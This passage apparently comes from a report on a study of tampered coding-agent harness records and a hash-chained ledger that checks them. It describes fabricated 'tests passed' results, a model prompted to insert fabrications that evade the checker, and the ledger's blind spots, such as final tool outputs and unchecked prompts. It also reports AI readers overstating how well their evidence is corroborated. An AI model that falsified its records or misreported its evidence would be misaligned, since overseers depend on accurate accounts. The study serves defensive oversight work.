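Sonnet 5 itself, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then read the harness records. They also received the failing test's output from before the run and a diff of the final code, neither of which the harness had written. They had to describe the agent's steps, name the fault in the software, and decide whether anyone had altered the record. For each answer, they had to quote their evidence and label its source.

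Different groups of people repeated parts of the test on smaller samples. Five people looked for faults and 20 looked for alterations, and each group decided by majority.

| | Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the fault, with the record | 91% | 74% | 81% | 11 of 14 |
| Named the fault, from the final code alone | 17% | 14% | 3% | Not tested |
| Evidence the reader called corroborated | 87% | 96% | 94% | Not tested |
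| Evidence corroborated under a fixed rule | 69% | 41% | 48% | Not tested |
| Altered records flagged | 49% | 85% | 49% | 37% |
| Unaltered records flagged | 5% | 42% | 20% | 10% |

The records clearly helped with finding faults. Some of that benefit came from the two added items, since Sonnet named the fault in 64% of runs when given only those. The rates may also be a little high, because three models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro itself, graded the answers, and people who regraded a sample were stricter.

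The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. They overstated the share of their quotations that were corroborated, meaning taken from something other than the agent's own words, by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. This was under a lenient rule that counted any tool output the harness had stored as corroboration. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from the two items written outside the harness, and 4% to 15%, depending on the model, did not appear in the material at all.

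The researchers had predicted that Sonnet would overstate its evidence by at least 10 points on runs driven by GPT-5.5, and it did so by 30. Five people who checked 100 of the rule's decisions agreed with 82. The overstatement is too large for errors in the rule to explain, at least for Gemini and DeepSeek. A reader who asks a model to summarise a harness record should therefore not rely on what the model says about how well the evidence supports its summary.

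### Noticing an altered record

To test whether the readers could spot alterations, the researchers copied 115 records and, in each copy, removed one message, added one or changed one (for example, from a failed test to a passed one). They refined the script that made these alterations until Sonnet, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, could pick the altered one only 57.5% of the time. The results therefore apply to fairly careful alterations, and clumsier ones would probably be easier to spot.

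Gemini flagged far more altered records than Sonnet did, but it also flagged far more unaltered ones. Both models' flag rates were 43.5 percentage points higher for altered records than for unaltered ones, so by that measure Gemini was no better at telling them apart. The difference was 29 points for DeepSeek and 27 for the human majority.

Most records are presumably unaltered in practice, so false alarms could outnumber correct flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 records contain an alteration. Sonnet would flag about 24 of them and 49 unaltered records, while Gemini would flag about 43 of them and 396 unaltered records. About two-thirds of the records an investigator checked using Sonnet would be unaltered, and she would still miss about half of the altered ones.

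Missing messages were especially hard to notice. The researchers went back to the aider records in which they had made the harness leave out a reply or add an invented sentence. They asked Sonnet and DeepSeek directly whether each record was faithful.

| Record | Sonnet called it unfaithful | DeepSeek called it unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 of 13 | 11 of 14 |
| A reply left out | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
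| A sentence added | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

Neither model could reliably tell a record with a missing reply from an honest one. Sonnet flagged every added sentence, probably because the sentence reported a test run that had no output in the record. DeepSeek flagged 11 out of 14, but it flagged honest records just as often, so this is not evidence that it detected the additions. When asked only to explain what had happened, Sonnet quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times.

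### How a second writer checks the harness

A reader has nothing to compare the harness record with, and a seal the harness computes over its own record doesn't supply anything. Dai and colleagues therefore added a second writer, which keeps a ledger of the same run. It relies on two things that every harness has to do: call the model, and act on the computer. The procedure is:

1. A proxy between the harness and the model logs every request and every reply. Harnesses normally send a tool's result to the model in the next request, so this log contains most tool results too.
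2. A monitor in the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent runs, logs each process that starts and each file that changes. The researchers later added each process's exit code.
3. Both sets of entries go into a hash-chained ledger stored outside the harness, and a public service timestamps the latest row.
4. Another program copies the harness record while the harness is writing it, so any later edit will show.
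5. After the run, a program divides the harness record into units. Each unit is one piece of the agent's text, the inputs to one tool call, or one tool's output.
6. The program looks for each ledger unit in the harness record. If a unit is missing there, the harness left it out.
7. It then looks for each unit of the harness record in the ledger. If a unit has no match, the harness added it or changed it.

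Suppose the harness in the date-parser example sends "2 of 43 tests failed" to the model but deletes that result from its record. Step 6 would find the omission. If the harness also stores "43 of 43 passed" in its place, step 7 would find that nothing in the ledger matches the new text.

The program compares text without judging whether a passage looks suspicious, so a plausible fabrication is no harder to catch than a clumsy one. The whole mechanism takes about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each record format.

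It also needs a short list of exemptions, because a harness sometimes legitimately writes text that it never sends to the model. For example, mini-swe-agent adds a note that an action "was not executed" when the agent submits its work. Without an exemption, step 7 would report that note as a fabrication.

Giving a model the ledger is a poor substitute for this comparison. On the original 140 runs, each model's rate of naming the fault changed by at most two percentage points when the ledger was added. The researchers did not test whether the models could find alterations when given the ledger.

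### How well the comparison worked

The main tests used new runs driven by other models and gave the program one record at a time, as an investigator would have to do.

| Runs | Alterations found | Unaltered records flagged in error | Conditions for the false-alarm figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven by DeepSeek, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 | Only the exemptions named beforehand |
| The same runs | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 | All exemptions, including some added after the researchers had read these records |
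| Driven by GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 | All rules and exemptions fixed before the runs |
| Driven by GPT-5.5, the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 | The same fixed rules |

In the DeepSeek runs, the program found 43 of 44 omissions, 38 of 43 fabrications and all 28 rewrites. The false-alarm figure of 1 in 115 is too favourable, because the researchers added exemptions after seeing what the program had flagged. Most of the 37 earlier false alarms came from the last tool output of a run, which the harness stores but never sends to the model.

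The GPT-5.5 runs are therefore the better test, but they include only 84 records, so zero false alarms is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4%. The rules were strict enough to reject mismatched records. When the researchers compared each of 199 unaltered records with the ledger from a different task's run, the program flagged all of them.

The zero refers to step 7, the search for text that the harness added or changed. Step 6 reported missing messages in 15 of those 84 unaltered records. These reports were correct because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from those records.

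The researchers also tested a deliberate attack, in which they gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger and asked it to add one fabrication to each of 100 records without being caught. The program caught all 65 fabrications that used new text. It missed the other 35, which repeated genuine text from elsewhere in the record, because it checked only that the text appeared somewhere in the ledger.

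This gap could matter in ordinary disputes. If the date-parser tests had passed before an edit and nobody had rerun them since, a harness could add a second copy of the earlier "43 passed" after the edit. The researchers repaired the program so that each repeat of the agent's words or tool calls needs its own match in the ledger. The repaired version caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline records that the original version had accepted. It might well still accept the second "43 passed", because it allows repeated tool outputs, which harnesses sometimes store twice for good reason.

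### The provider's copies and the cost of storage

Whoever runs the sandbox could rewrite the ledger. To see whether an outsider could detect this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the program reached the same findings from either source. If the provider released such copies, the customer whose files disappeared could use them to check a ledger kept by the company that ran the agent.

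She might not get copies of every call. For the two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls, although all of those copies matched. The researchers tested only one provider, and retrieved the copies for the 84 runs within 24 hours.

The ledger needs about as much storage as the harness records it checks, 1.08 times their size in the GPT-5.5 runs. The ledger as stored took 2.78 times as much space because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the second writer saved each version. The proxy added about a millisecond to a typical model call.

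### A failed test that everyone records as passed

The comparison assumes that the harness tells the model the truth and lies only in its record. A harness that lies to both is harder to catch. The researchers built one by adding code to mini-swe-agent that intercepted failed test results. In the date-parser example, it would work like this:

1. The test program finds two failures and returns exit code 1.
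2. The added code replaces the output with "43 passed" and the exit code with 0.
3. The harness stores the false result in its record.
4. It sends the same false result to the model in the next request.
5. The proxy faithfully logs that request, so the false result enters the ledger as well.

The harness record and the ledger's copy of the model traffic now match, so comparing them in either direction finds nothing wrong. The provider's copy doesn't help, because the provider received the same false message. The agent might then write "all tests pass" in its notes in good faith.

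The remaining evidence is the exit code that the sandbox monitor logged when the test program finished. The monitor gets this code from the operating system before the harness can change it, so the ledger has a 1 where the harness record has a 0. A separate check compares the two codes and looks for recorded passes where the test process failed.

Of the 14 runs with the added code, 11 had a failed result for it to replace. The check flagged all 11 and none of the 14 ordinary runs used for comparison.

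The false results did less damage than the researchers expected, since the agent still fixed the software in 12 of the 14 runs. In the other two, Sonnet correctly reported that the fault remained when it had only the harness record. When it also had the ledger, it reported both faults as fixed, apparently because the false result appeared in two places. DeepSeek was wrong about both runs with or without the ledger. Two runs are too few to give a rate, but they show that a second account can mislead a reader if both accounts depend on the same false message.

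### What the ledger cannot see

An exit code can show that a test program failed, but not which tests failed or what the program printed. If the harness changed "2 of 43 failed" to "1 of 43 failed" before anyone else saw it, the exit code would still be 1 and the ledger would contain the false count.

The last tool output of a run is especially hard to check because the harness never sends it to the model. In one GPT-5.5 run, the researchers changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in such an output, and the text comparison missed it. This gap matters because agents often run the tests at the end of a task. The exit code may reveal the change if the output came from a test program, but not if the last command only printed a file.

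The program also ignores some parts of the record, including the user's prompts, so a harness could add an instruction that the user never gave. In opencode's records, the program missed two changes to a copy of a file that the harness kept only for display.

The method also depends on the sandbox, because a harness that could write to the ledger or reach the model without the proxy could defeat it. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers blocked every network route except the proxy and did not let the harness write the ledger's independent entries. A company would have to maintain similar restrictions while letting its agents use the websites and services their work requires.

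The tests were also narrow, covering five harnesses and 14 coding tasks with a limit of seven minutes per run, and one research team ran them all. The harness that gave the model false information was a modified version of a single product. Nearly all the alterations were single changes made by the researchers' script or an attacking model, so detection rates could differ for a harness that falsifies many related entries at once.
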